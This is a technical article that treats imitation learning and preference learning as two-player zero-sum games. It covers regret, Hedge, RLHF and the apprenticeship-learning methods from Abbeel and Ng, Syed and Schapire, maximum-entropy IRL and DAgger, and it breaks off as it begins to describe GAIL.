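# Imitation learning and preference learning as two-player games

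## Policies, feedback, zero-sum games and regret

Imitation learning and preference learning are two ways of training a decision-making system when nobody can write its objective down as a formula. Imitation learning uses demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert at work. Preference learning uses comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two outputs. Both problems can be framed as a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Simple learning rules approximately solve such games. The theory of those rules developed in game theory and online prediction, and several methods for fine-tuning large language models now build on it.

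In imitation learning, an engineer might have a hundred recordings of a skilled driver on a motorway and want a controller that does about as well as the driver by the driver's own standard. The driver traded speed against comfort and safety in some proportion, but the recordings show only what the driver did. The controller's shortfall is called the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, under the true but unknown reward.

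The other problem starts from a system that already produces passable output, such as a language model that writes summaries. Scoring summaries consistently out of ten is hard, but saying which of two is better is often easier. The developer wants a model whose summaries win such comparisons. The judgments may not reflect any single score, particularly when they come from many people.

Game-based methods approach both problems by reduction. A reduction turns a new problem into a familiar one that already has a solver, and it guarantees that an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the familiar problem implies an error of at most some stated function of $\epsilon$ on the new one. Any better solver for the familiar problem is therefore also a better solver for the new one, though the reduction does not make the familiar problem easier. The doctoral thesis *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026)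 reduces both problems to "no-regret" learning and leaves the choice of no-regret method to the user.

### Policies and the performance difference lemma

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state drawn from a distribution that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The number of steps $H$ is called the horizon. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each action in each state. Running it from a random starting state produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$, and the policy's performance $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward.

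Three further quantities describe a policy from the inside. The value $V^{\pi}_h(s)$ is the reward that $\pi$ can expect from step $h$ to the end if it stands in state $s$. The action value $Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A^{\pi}_h(s,a)=Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)-V^{\pi}_h(s),$$

which is positive when $a$ is better than what $\pi$ does on average in that state.

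An identity known as the performance difference lemma connects the advantages of one policy to the performance of another. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for rewards that shrink over an endless future. For a finite horizon, as Swamy gives it, the lemma reads

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\pi'}_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

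When the first policy runs, each of its actions gains or loses some amount compared with handing control to the second policy at that step. The sum of these amounts is the difference in performance between the two policies.

To prove this, we add $V^{\pi'}_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-V^{\pi'}_h(s_h)$ to the reward at each step along a trajectory of $\pi$. The added terms telescope to $-V^{\pi'}_1(s_1)$, so the expected sum of the adjusted rewards is $J(\pi)-J(\pi')$. Given the state and action at step $h$, the adjusted reward has expectation $A^{\pi'}_h(s_h,a_h)$, so the expected sum also equals the right-hand side.

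The states come from $\pi$ and the advantages from $\pi'$. Kakade and Langford used this to warn that in reinforcement learning, the training of a policy by trial and error on a reward, a policy may have almost nothing to gain at the states it now visits and still be far from optimal, because a better policy would visit other states. In imitation learning, where $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi'$ the expert, the imitation gap is the sum of the learner's errors, measured by the expert's advantage function, at the states *the learner* reaches, while demonstrations cover the states the expert reached.

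### Language models as policies

A language model fits this framework in two ways. In the first, each action is a single token, which is a word or part of one. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the transition appends the new token, and the horizon $H$ is the length of the response. Reward usually arrives only once the response is complete and can be judged. Swamy describes the process as a walk down a tree, which has $2^H$ possible outcomes even with only two choices at each step.

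The second way treats the whole response $y$ as one action taken in response to a prompt $x$, so that the horizon is one. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey of game-based training, write the alignment problem in this form, with a distribution over prompts and a policy that samples entire responses. It is the same model in both cases, since

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(y_h\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{h-1}).$$

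When a whole response is treated as a single action, there are no later states and expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so the theory of matrix games applies directly. But the number of actions is enormous, about $10^{470}$ for 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The token-level view is still useful because training acts on token probabilities, and because it shows how an early mistake can spoil the rest of the response.

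### Behavioral cloning and the reward-model pipeline

The simplest answer to the copying problem is behavioral cloning. It treats each recorded pair of state and expert action as a labelled example and fits the policy by supervised learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning, and the demonstrations are reference answers. It is stable and uses few resources because it needs no further interaction with the environment.

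The weakness of cloning follows from the lemma. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each state the expert would visit, and after one error it never recovers and loses one unit at every remaining step. The chance of having erred by step $h$ is at most $h\epsilon$, so the expected loss can reach roughly $\epsilon H^2/2$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $H=100$, this is about 5 units. If the clone could recover at once, each error would lose one unit and the total would be 0.1. Swamy argues that no method confined to recorded data can rule out this quadratic growth in general, because one cannot tell from the data whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes. This is a worst case, and cloning may do well where recovery is easy.

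For comparisons the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It usually starts from a fine-tuned model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which generates pairs of responses for a judge to compare. The next step fits a reward model $r(x,y)$, a function that gives each response a score. The link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

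$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Here $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference and a difference of 2 to 88%. The fit picks the scores under which the recorded judgments are most probable. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

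where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The pipeline assumes that one score per response can reproduce the judgments. Suppose the judges, as a group, tend to prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. To match these preferences, a Bradley–Terry model would need $r(a)>r(b)>r(c)>r(a)$, which is impossible. Swamy points out that pooling raters who disagree can produce such intransitive preferences. We can still model the preference function $\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$ directly, without deriving it from a score. This function takes two responses as input, which is one reason to look for a two-player formulation.

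### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

A finite zero-sum game is a matrix $M$. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same moment, and the entry is the loss of the row player and the gain of the column player. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, use rock, paper, scissors as their example, with a loss of 1 for losing, 0 for winning and ½ for a tie. A player who always picks the same row is easy to beat, so strategies are in general probability distributions. If the players use distributions $x$ and $y$, the expected payoff is

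$$U(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}x_i\,M_{ij}\,y_j,$$

which the row player wants small and the column player wants large.

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a known opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. One might expect the player who moves second, with the opponent's distribution in view, to have an edge. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that there is none:

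$$\min_x\max_y U(x,y)=\max_y\min_x U(x,y)=v.$$

The common number $v$ is the value of the game. A row player who plays an equilibrium strategy loses at most $v$ on average, whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the strategy.

Numerical methods only approximate an equilibrium, so there has to be a measure of how close a pair $(\hat x,\hat y)$ is. Comparing its payoff with $v$ will not do. In the children's game rock against rock pays ½, which is exactly the value, yet either player would gain by switching to paper. The duality gap repairs this by letting both players switch:

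$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat x,\hat y)=\max_y U(\hat x,y)-\min_x U(x,\hat y).$$

The duality gap is the total that the two players could gain by best-responding to the current strategies. If both play rock, the first player could raise their payoff to 1 by switching to paper, and the second could lower that payoff to 0 by doing the same, so the gap is $1-0=1$. If both randomize evenly, neither can move the payoff from ½, so the gap is $½-½=0$. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium.

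Both learning problems can be written as two-player zero-sum games. In imitation learning, the row player picks a policy and the column player, the discriminator, picks a reward function. The payoff is the expert's expected reward minus the learner's under that function. If the class of reward functions contains the true one, a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the worst function in the class also does nearly as well under the true one. In preference learning, both players pick policies, and a policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response to the opponent's, minus ½. Cai and colleagues note that an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

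### Regret and Hedge

Finding an equilibrium directly takes a linear program over the whole matrix, which is hopeless when the rows are policies. The alternative is to let the players learn by playing. In each round $t=1,\dots,T$ a learner spreads probability $p_t$ over $N$ options, then sees a loss $\ell_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for every option and pays the average $p_t\cdot\ell_t$. Nothing restricts how the losses arise. An adversary may choose them with knowledge of $p_t$. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed option in hindsight:

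$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\cdot\ell_t-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}.$$

A no-regret method is one for which $R_T/T$ tends to zero on every sequence of losses.

Swamy gives a small example of what this requires. Of three options, the first has a loss of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, the second has the reverse, and the third always has a loss of 0.01. Suppose a learner starts with the first option and then always picks whichever option did best in the previous round. It alternates between the first two options, switching to each one just as its loss becomes 1, so it incurs the maximum loss in every round. It never tries the third option, which is never the best in a single round but has the lowest total loss over time.

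The remedy is to keep a running account and to move gradually. In the Hedge algorithm of Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, all options start out equal and each round multiplies an option's probability by an exponential of its loss:

$$p_{t+1,i}=\frac{p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}}{\sum_j p_{t,j}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,j}}}.$$

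The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the probabilities respond to losses. If the rule uses gains instead of losses, the sign in the exponent flips. The rule is also called multiplicative weights, and Arora, Hazan and Kale describe its variants in a range of fields. It can also be described as a small improvement step with a KL penalty, and policy-gradient training uses it in this form.

In the example, after an even number $t$ of rounds, the first two options have each lost $t/2$ and the third has lost $0.01t$. Hedge therefore gives the third option probability $1/(1+2e^{-0.49\eta t})$. With $\eta=0.5$, that probability is 45% after two rounds, 85% after ten and 98.5% after twenty. The totals over a thousand rounds are as follows.

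| Rule | Total loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| First or second option throughout | 500 | 490 |
| Third option throughout | 10 | 0 |
| Last round's winner | 1,000 | 990 |
| Hedge with $\eta=0.5$ | about 12.7 | about 2.7 |

In this example, always choosing the option with the lowest total loss so far would also have picked the third option from the third round on. But an opponent who can predict the choice can exploit any rule that puts all its probability on one option. With two options, the opponent assigns a loss of 1 to the rule's choice and 0 to the other. After $T$ rounds the rule has lost $T$, while one of the two fixed options has lost at most $T/2$. Spreading the probability across options makes a general guarantee possible.

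For Hedge the guarantee comes from tracking one number, the total weight $W$ of all options before the probabilities are rescaled. It starts at 1. A round with losses $\ell_t$ shrinks it at least by the factor $e^{-(1-e^{-\eta})\,p_t\cdot\ell_t}$, so a learner with a large cumulative loss must end with a tiny $W$. Yet $W$ can never fall below the weight of the best option, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}/N$ if that option's total loss is $L^*$. Putting the two facts together gives

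$$L_{\text{Hedge}}\le\frac{\eta L^*+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

In the example this caps the loss at 15.5, against an actual 12.7. For $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, derives the tidier worst-case form

$$R_T\le\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

The average regret thus falls like $1/\sqrt T$. If we know in advance that the best option will lose at most $\tilde L$, Freund and Schapire's sharper bound limits regret to $\sqrt{2\tilde L\ln N}+\ln N$. With $\tilde L=10$, as in the example, this bound is 5.8, compared with 47 for the worst-case bound.

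Hedge's regret bound depends on the number of options only through its logarithm. This makes the method conceivable for language, since the natural logarithm of $10^{470}$ is about 1,082. The exact computation is still infeasible, because Hedge requires the loss of every option in every round and no one can list every response to a prompt. Practical methods approximate the exact update with a neural network and a sample of responses, so the bound holds only up to the approximation error.

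### From low regret to equilibrium

Now let two such learners play each other. In round $t$ the row player uses $x_t$ and the column player $y_t$. The row player's regret is $R^x=\sum_t U(x_t,y_t)-\min_x\sum_t U(x,y_t)$, and the column player's, with signs reversed, is $R^y=\max_y\sum_t U(x_t,y)-\sum_t U(x_t,y_t)$. Add the two. The payoffs actually received cancel, and division by $T$ leaves

$$\max_y\frac1T\sum_t U(x_t,y)-\min_x\frac1T\sum_t U(x,y_t)=\frac{R^x+R^y}{T}.$$

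Since $U$ is linear in each strategy, an average of payoffs is the payoff of the average strategy. Writing $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages over all rounds, the left-hand side is the duality gap, so

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x,\bar y)=\frac{R^x+R^y}{T}.$$

If both players have no regret, the right-hand side goes to zero and the average strategies approach equilibrium. Neither player needs to know the matrix or reason about the other's motives.

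The theorem is often named after Freund and Schapire, whose 1996 paper turned it into a concrete algorithm and gave a new proof of von Neumann's theorem. According to Orabona, game theorists widely knew versions of it in the 1950s, but nobody had published one. The theorem also extends beyond matrices to any $U$ that is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, though the equality then becomes an upper bound. *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) proves the same bound for a broader family of strategy sets.

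With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $N$ options on each side, two Hedge players reach a gap of $\epsilon$ after at most about $8\ln N/\epsilon^2$ rounds. For a gap of 0.1, the bound is 879 rounds in rock, paper, scissors and about 866,000 for the 100-token responses above. Each of those 866,000 rounds requires an update over the full set of responses, so the theorem is better read as describing what an idealized procedure would achieve than as a training recipe.

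Freund and Schapire analyzed the variant in which only one player learns. The row player runs Hedge, and the column player sees $x_t$ and plays a best response. A player who best-responds in every round cannot have positive regret, so $R^y\le0$ and the gap is at most $R^x/T$. This variant suits imitation well when the worst reward function for a given policy is easy to compute.

Swamy points out another benefit of a best-responding opponent. The row player's average payoff over the rounds is then $\frac1T\sum_t\max_y U(x_t,y)$, which exceeds the value of the game by at most $R^x/T$. Some round must be no worse than the average, so at least one strategy $x_t$ is near-optimal, and a developer who can identify it can keep it and discard the rest.

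When both players learn, the guarantee covers only their average strategies, because the strategies themselves may circle the equilibrium forever. For policies, the average in the theorem means drawing one of the $T$ policies at random at the start and following it to the end of the trajectory. Averaging the action probabilities at each state instead can produce a policy that behaves like none of its components, because performance over several steps is not linear in those probabilities. For a language model, using the theorem's average would mean storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each prompt.

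## Learning from demonstrations as a game against an unknown reward (2004–2011)

An engineer who cannot write down a driver's reward function can often still list what it depends on, such as collisions, speed and choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng (2004) built an imitation method on such a list in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the reward in state $s$ is a weighted sum $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a vector of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, and $w^*$ is a vector of unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The tasks have no fixed end, so a discount factor $\gamma<1$ multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$.

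Under this assumption, $k$ numbers determine a policy's performance. They are its feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=w^*\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations. If the learner's lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of them, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

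$$|J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)|=|w^*\cdot(\mu_E-\mu(\pi))|\le\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

This holds for every admissible $w^*$, so a learner that matches the expert's features also matches the expert's performance without having to learn the weights.

To match the expert's features, Abbeel and Ng keep a list of policies. In each round, they find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, they stop. Otherwise, they use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and add it to the list. When the search stops, some mixture of the listed policies has features within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, though the weights found here need not resemble the expert's.

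In a driving simulator, one of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each recording. The learned controllers reproduced all five styles. For a careful style that favored the right lane, the right-lane feature was 0.598 for the driver and 0.604 for the controller. For a style that aimed to hit other cars, the collision feature was 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the controller. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so the evidence of success is how closely the controllers matched the driver. In a separate test on a grid, where the true reward was known and linear in the features, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than direct copying needed.

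### A game over feature weights

The inequality above has an absolute value on its left-hand side. It guarantees that the learner is almost as good as the expert, and also that it is almost as bad. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the second half of the guarantee by writing the problem as a zero-sum game. They let the features range from −1 to 1 and required the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. A weight vector is then a probability distribution over features, which is just what a mixed strategy over $k$ options looks like. The learner's strategy $\psi$ is a distribution over deterministic policies, and the game is

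$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big).$$

The payoff is how much the learner outperforms the expert, so the learner maximizes it and the reward player minimizes it. This reverses the sign used earlier for the imitation game. The matrix has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, and each entry is how much that policy exceeds the expert on that feature.

The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's theorem, it is the same if the learner moves second, after seeing the weights. The learner can then play an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as any expert.

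The value can be strictly positive. Suppose the expert's features are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the learner can choose between policy A, with $(1, 0.2)$, and policy B, with $(0.3, 0.9)$. The leads over the expert are:

| | Policy A | Policy B | A with probability 3/7, otherwise B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Feature 2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

Either policy alone can do worse than the expert. A falls 0.3 short if only the second feature matters, and B falls 0.2 short if only the first does. The mixture has features $(0.6, 0.6)$, so it beats the expert by 0.1 under any non-negative weights that sum to one. No other mixture of A and B guarantees more, because both policies beat the expert by exactly 0.1 when the weights are equal. A method that tries to match the expert would aim for $(0.5, 0.5)$ and miss this gain.

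The gain depends on knowing the sign of each feature's weight. If the first feature were harmful, with a true weight of −1, the mixture's lead of 0.1 would become a deficit of 0.1. When a feature's sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire include both the feature and its negative, so that a lead on one is a shortfall on the other. If every feature has its negative in the list, the value of the game is zero and the learner can do no better than imitate the expert, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Any guaranteed improvement on the expert therefore comes from the designer's prior knowledge of the features.

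Syed and Schapire run Hedge on the rows, since there are only $k$ of them, while the columns are far too numerous to list. All features start with equal weight, and each of $T$ rounds has three steps:

1. Compute an optimal policy $\pi_t$ for the reward $w_t\cdot\phi(s)$ with any standard solver.
2. Compute or estimate its feature expectations $\mu(\pi_t)$.
3. Multiply the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{g_{t,i}}$ and rescale the weights to sum to one.

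Here $g_{t,i}$ is the policy's lead on feature $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$. Features on which the learner leads lose weight relative to those on which it lags, so the lagging features count more in choosing the next policy. The output is an even mixture of the $T$ policies.

In the example, policy A is the best response when the first feature has the larger weight, and policy B is the best response when the second does. Each round of A shifts weight toward the second feature in proportion to $0.5+0.3=0.8$, and each round of B shifts it back in proportion to $0.4+0.2=0.6$. The weights stay near balance only if there are three rounds of A for every four of B. A is then used in 3/7 of the rounds, which matches its share in the equilibrium, even though each round uses only one policy.

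With enough demonstrations, the mixture performs at least as well as the expert plus $v^*-\epsilon$, with high probability. The number of rounds that suffices is

$$T\ge\frac{9\ln k}{2\,(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is a third of what remains of $\epsilon$ after subtracting the approximation errors. Abbeel and Ng's bound grows like $k\ln k$ for a fixed accuracy, and this one like $\ln k$. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies $k\ln k$ by 300 and $\ln k$ by 3. Since every round requires the solution of a reinforcement learning problem, the saving is large on paper. Both results are worst-case bounds, however. With ten features, no approximation error and $\epsilon(1-\gamma)=0.1$, the formula asks for about 9,300 rounds, whereas Abbeel and Ng had stopped at 30 in their simulator. The paper also has a smaller bound on the number of demonstrations, but Syed and Schapire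 thought that the same analysis would apply to the older algorithm.

Their own experiment used a similar simulator, with a three-lane highway and features for speed, avoiding collisions with other cars and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, and another drove slowly, tried to hit cars and left the road. A third run had no demonstrator and set the expert's features to zero, so the learner maximized its own worst-case reward.

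| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

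Feature matching copied both experts, including their faults, while the game method improved on both. With the fast expert, it cut collisions by more than half without slowing down, presumably because the reward player could have put all its weight on the speed feature if the car had fallen behind the expert there. With the bad expert, its results were the same as with no expert, so those demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing. The improvement came from the designers knowing the signs of the three features. The experiment illustrates the theory convincingly, but a toy problem with three features cannot show how often designers know the signs in a realistic task.

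### Primal and dual methods

In Syed and Schapire's algorithm, the reward player takes no-regret steps and the policy player best-responds. These roles can be swapped. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls a method primal if the policy takes the no-regret steps against a best-responding reward function, and dual if the reward function takes them against a best-responding policy. Syed and Schapire's algorithm is dual by this definition, since it uses multiplicative weights to update the feature weights, and the paper also classifies Abbeel and Ng's as dual. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) and Swamy's thesis classify Syed and Schapire's algorithm as primal.

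The distinction matters first for how much interaction training requires. To compute a best response, the policy player must solve a reinforcement learning problem from scratch, which in the worst case takes a number of interactions exponential in the horizon. With two actions and 50 steps, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible action sequences. A primal method avoids repeating this search only if its no-regret step is small. Swamy and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a no-regret step that fully optimizes the policy against the average of all past rewards requires as much interaction as a best response.

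A dual method uses more computation, but it tests each reward function by fully training a policy on it. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that new policies trained on the final rewards from modern primal methods are often weak, even in the original environment. This is a serious drawback for a user who wants to reuse the reward in a new setting, but it matters less if the user only needs the policy.

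Dual methods have their own drawback, as the A-and-B example showed. The policy player switches between extreme policies as the weights change, and only the mixture is near equilibrium. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee by itself. Which one does so depends on the unknown weights; it is A if the first feature matters most and B if the second does. Abbeel and Ng suggested that the designer inspect the candidates and choose.

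Another solution is to make the best response itself random. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that feature matching is ambiguous. Many weight vectors make the same behavior optimal (with all weights at zero, everything is optimal), and many mixtures of policies have the same features. Among all distributions over paths that match the expert's features, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that favors no path beyond what the matching requires. In an environment without randomness, it has the form

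$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of the features along path $\zeta$, $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e\approx2.7$ times as likely.

To see this as a dual method, add the entropy $\mathcal{H}(P)$ to the learner's payoff:

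$$\min_\theta\max_P\;\theta\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim P}[f_\zeta]-\tilde f\,\big)+\mathcal{H}(P),$$

with $\tilde f$ the average feature totals of the demonstrations. For fixed $\theta$, the best $P$ is exactly the exponential distribution above. Substituting it leaves $\ln Z(\theta)-\theta\cdot\tilde f$, which is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated paths. So the reward player's problem is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, and it is convex. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's feature totals minus the learner's expected ones, so each step raises the weight of whatever the expert collects more of. Ziebart and colleagues took these steps with exponentiated gradient, a multiplicative update of the same family as Hedge. The entropy term means that small changes in $\theta$ cause only small changes in the policy, and the final policy can stand alone.

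To respond, the learner must sum over all paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. A backward pass through the states, similar to dynamic programming, computes this sum, and a forward pass then gives the expected visits to each state. Both passes require a known model of the environment. When transitions are random, the tractable version is approximate and assumes that the randomness has little effect on behavior.

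The researchers tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 withheld trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route that the driver took. The best competing method, which modeled each turn separately, reached 77.7%, and a rule that picked the fastest route reached 72.4%. The share of trips with at least 90% overlap was 53.0%, compared with 50.8% and 43.1% for the other two methods. These advantages are statistically significant but small. They measure how well the model predicts drivers' routes, and the recordings do not show whether the drivers would have been as satisfied with the predicted routes as with their own.

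### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

All the methods so far learn from a fixed set of recordings. They can handle the states that the learner reaches because they run or simulate the learner and compare totals, but this requires solving a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly. If the expert is still available, asking what they would have done in those states takes less computation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this idea into an algorithm named DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

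The first round is behavioral cloning on the expert's trajectories. In each later round, the current policy runs in the environment, the expert labels every state the policy visits with the correct action, and the labelled states are added to the dataset. Supervised learning on the entire dataset then produces the next policy. After $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In an optional variant, the expert takes over the controls with probability $\beta_i$ in round $i$, which shrinks over time. This keeps the inaccurate early policies from filling the dataset with irrelevant states.

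The analysis treats each round as one loss in an online-learning problem. Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be a loss that is at least the probability that $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in state $s$, and let $d_{\pi_i}$ be the distribution of states that policy $\pi_i$ visits. The loss function of round $i$ is

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The states in this loss depend on the learner's own choice of $\pi_i$, which would invalidate an ordinary statistical argument. A regret bound survives because it allows losses to arise in any way. With $R_N$ for the regret,

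$$\min_i\ell_i(\pi_i)\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi_i)=\epsilon_N+\frac{R_N}{N},\qquad \epsilon_N=\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi).$$

The loss $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ measures how well the policy $\pi_i$ imitates the expert on the states it visits itself, which are the states it will face in use. If some policy in the class can imitate the expert on all the states collected, at least one $\pi_i$ therefore imitates the expert well on its own states.

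Training on the whole dataset means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss so far, a rule called Follow-the-Leader. Ross and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, which has enough curvature that a new batch of data can move the minimizer only slightly. This prevents an adversary from exploiting the rule, as it can when the options are discrete. Average regret then falls roughly like $1/N$, faster than the $1/\sqrt N$ of Hedge. Any other no-regret method could replace Follow-the-Leader.

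The performance difference lemma converts disagreements into lost reward. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by expert play to the end, costs at most $u$. After a number of rounds proportional to $uH$, up to logarithmic factors, some policy in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le uH\epsilon_N+O(1).$$

If the expert can recover from a mistake immediately, then $u=1$ and the first term grows only linearly with the horizon. But $u$ can be as large as $H$ if a single mistake is irreparable, and the bound is then no better than the worst case for cloning. The error $\epsilon_N$ can also exceed the error that cloning achieves on expert data, because it covers unusual states that early policies reach by mistake, where the expert may be harder to imitate than in the original recordings.

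DAgger requires more work from the expert than recording demonstrations does. The expert must be available in every round to give the right action in situations that the learner's actions led to. In driving, this means a human has to give steering commands for a car that does not follow them. The learner also has to run its flawed early policies, which is harmless in a video game but can be dangerous on a road.

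Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated steering on a track from which the kart could fall, and a linear controller learned to steer from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixes policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it no longer fell after 15 rounds.

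In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and the learner saw only features of the screen. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Over 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980, or 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Cloning stopped improving at a much shorter distance, often with Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario right next to one. Under DAgger, the learner reached these states itself, and the planner labeled them with actions that freed Mario.

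DAgger's advantage was smaller in a third test, on handwriting recognition. The system read words letter by letter and used its guess for each letter as an input when predicting the next, much as a language model conditions on its own earlier tokens. Classifying each letter alone gave 82% accuracy, training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier predictions, so there was less compounding of errors for DAgger to prevent.

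DAgger also inherits the faults of the loss it minimizes. In a simulated forest flight by Swamy and colleagues (2021), the expert passed trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A DAgger learner averaged the two and flew into the first tree, however many corrections it received. The paper's variant lets an adversary choose the loss from a class that rewards swerving in either direction, and its learner got through the forest.

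## Adversarial imitation and its guarantees (2016–2024)

A feature-based imitation game offers no guarantee when the true reward depends on a feature the designer left out. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) replaced the list of features with a neural network that can represent almost any reward function. Their method, GAIL, is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

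In GAIL the discriminator is a classifier. For each pair of state and action, its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The two players solve

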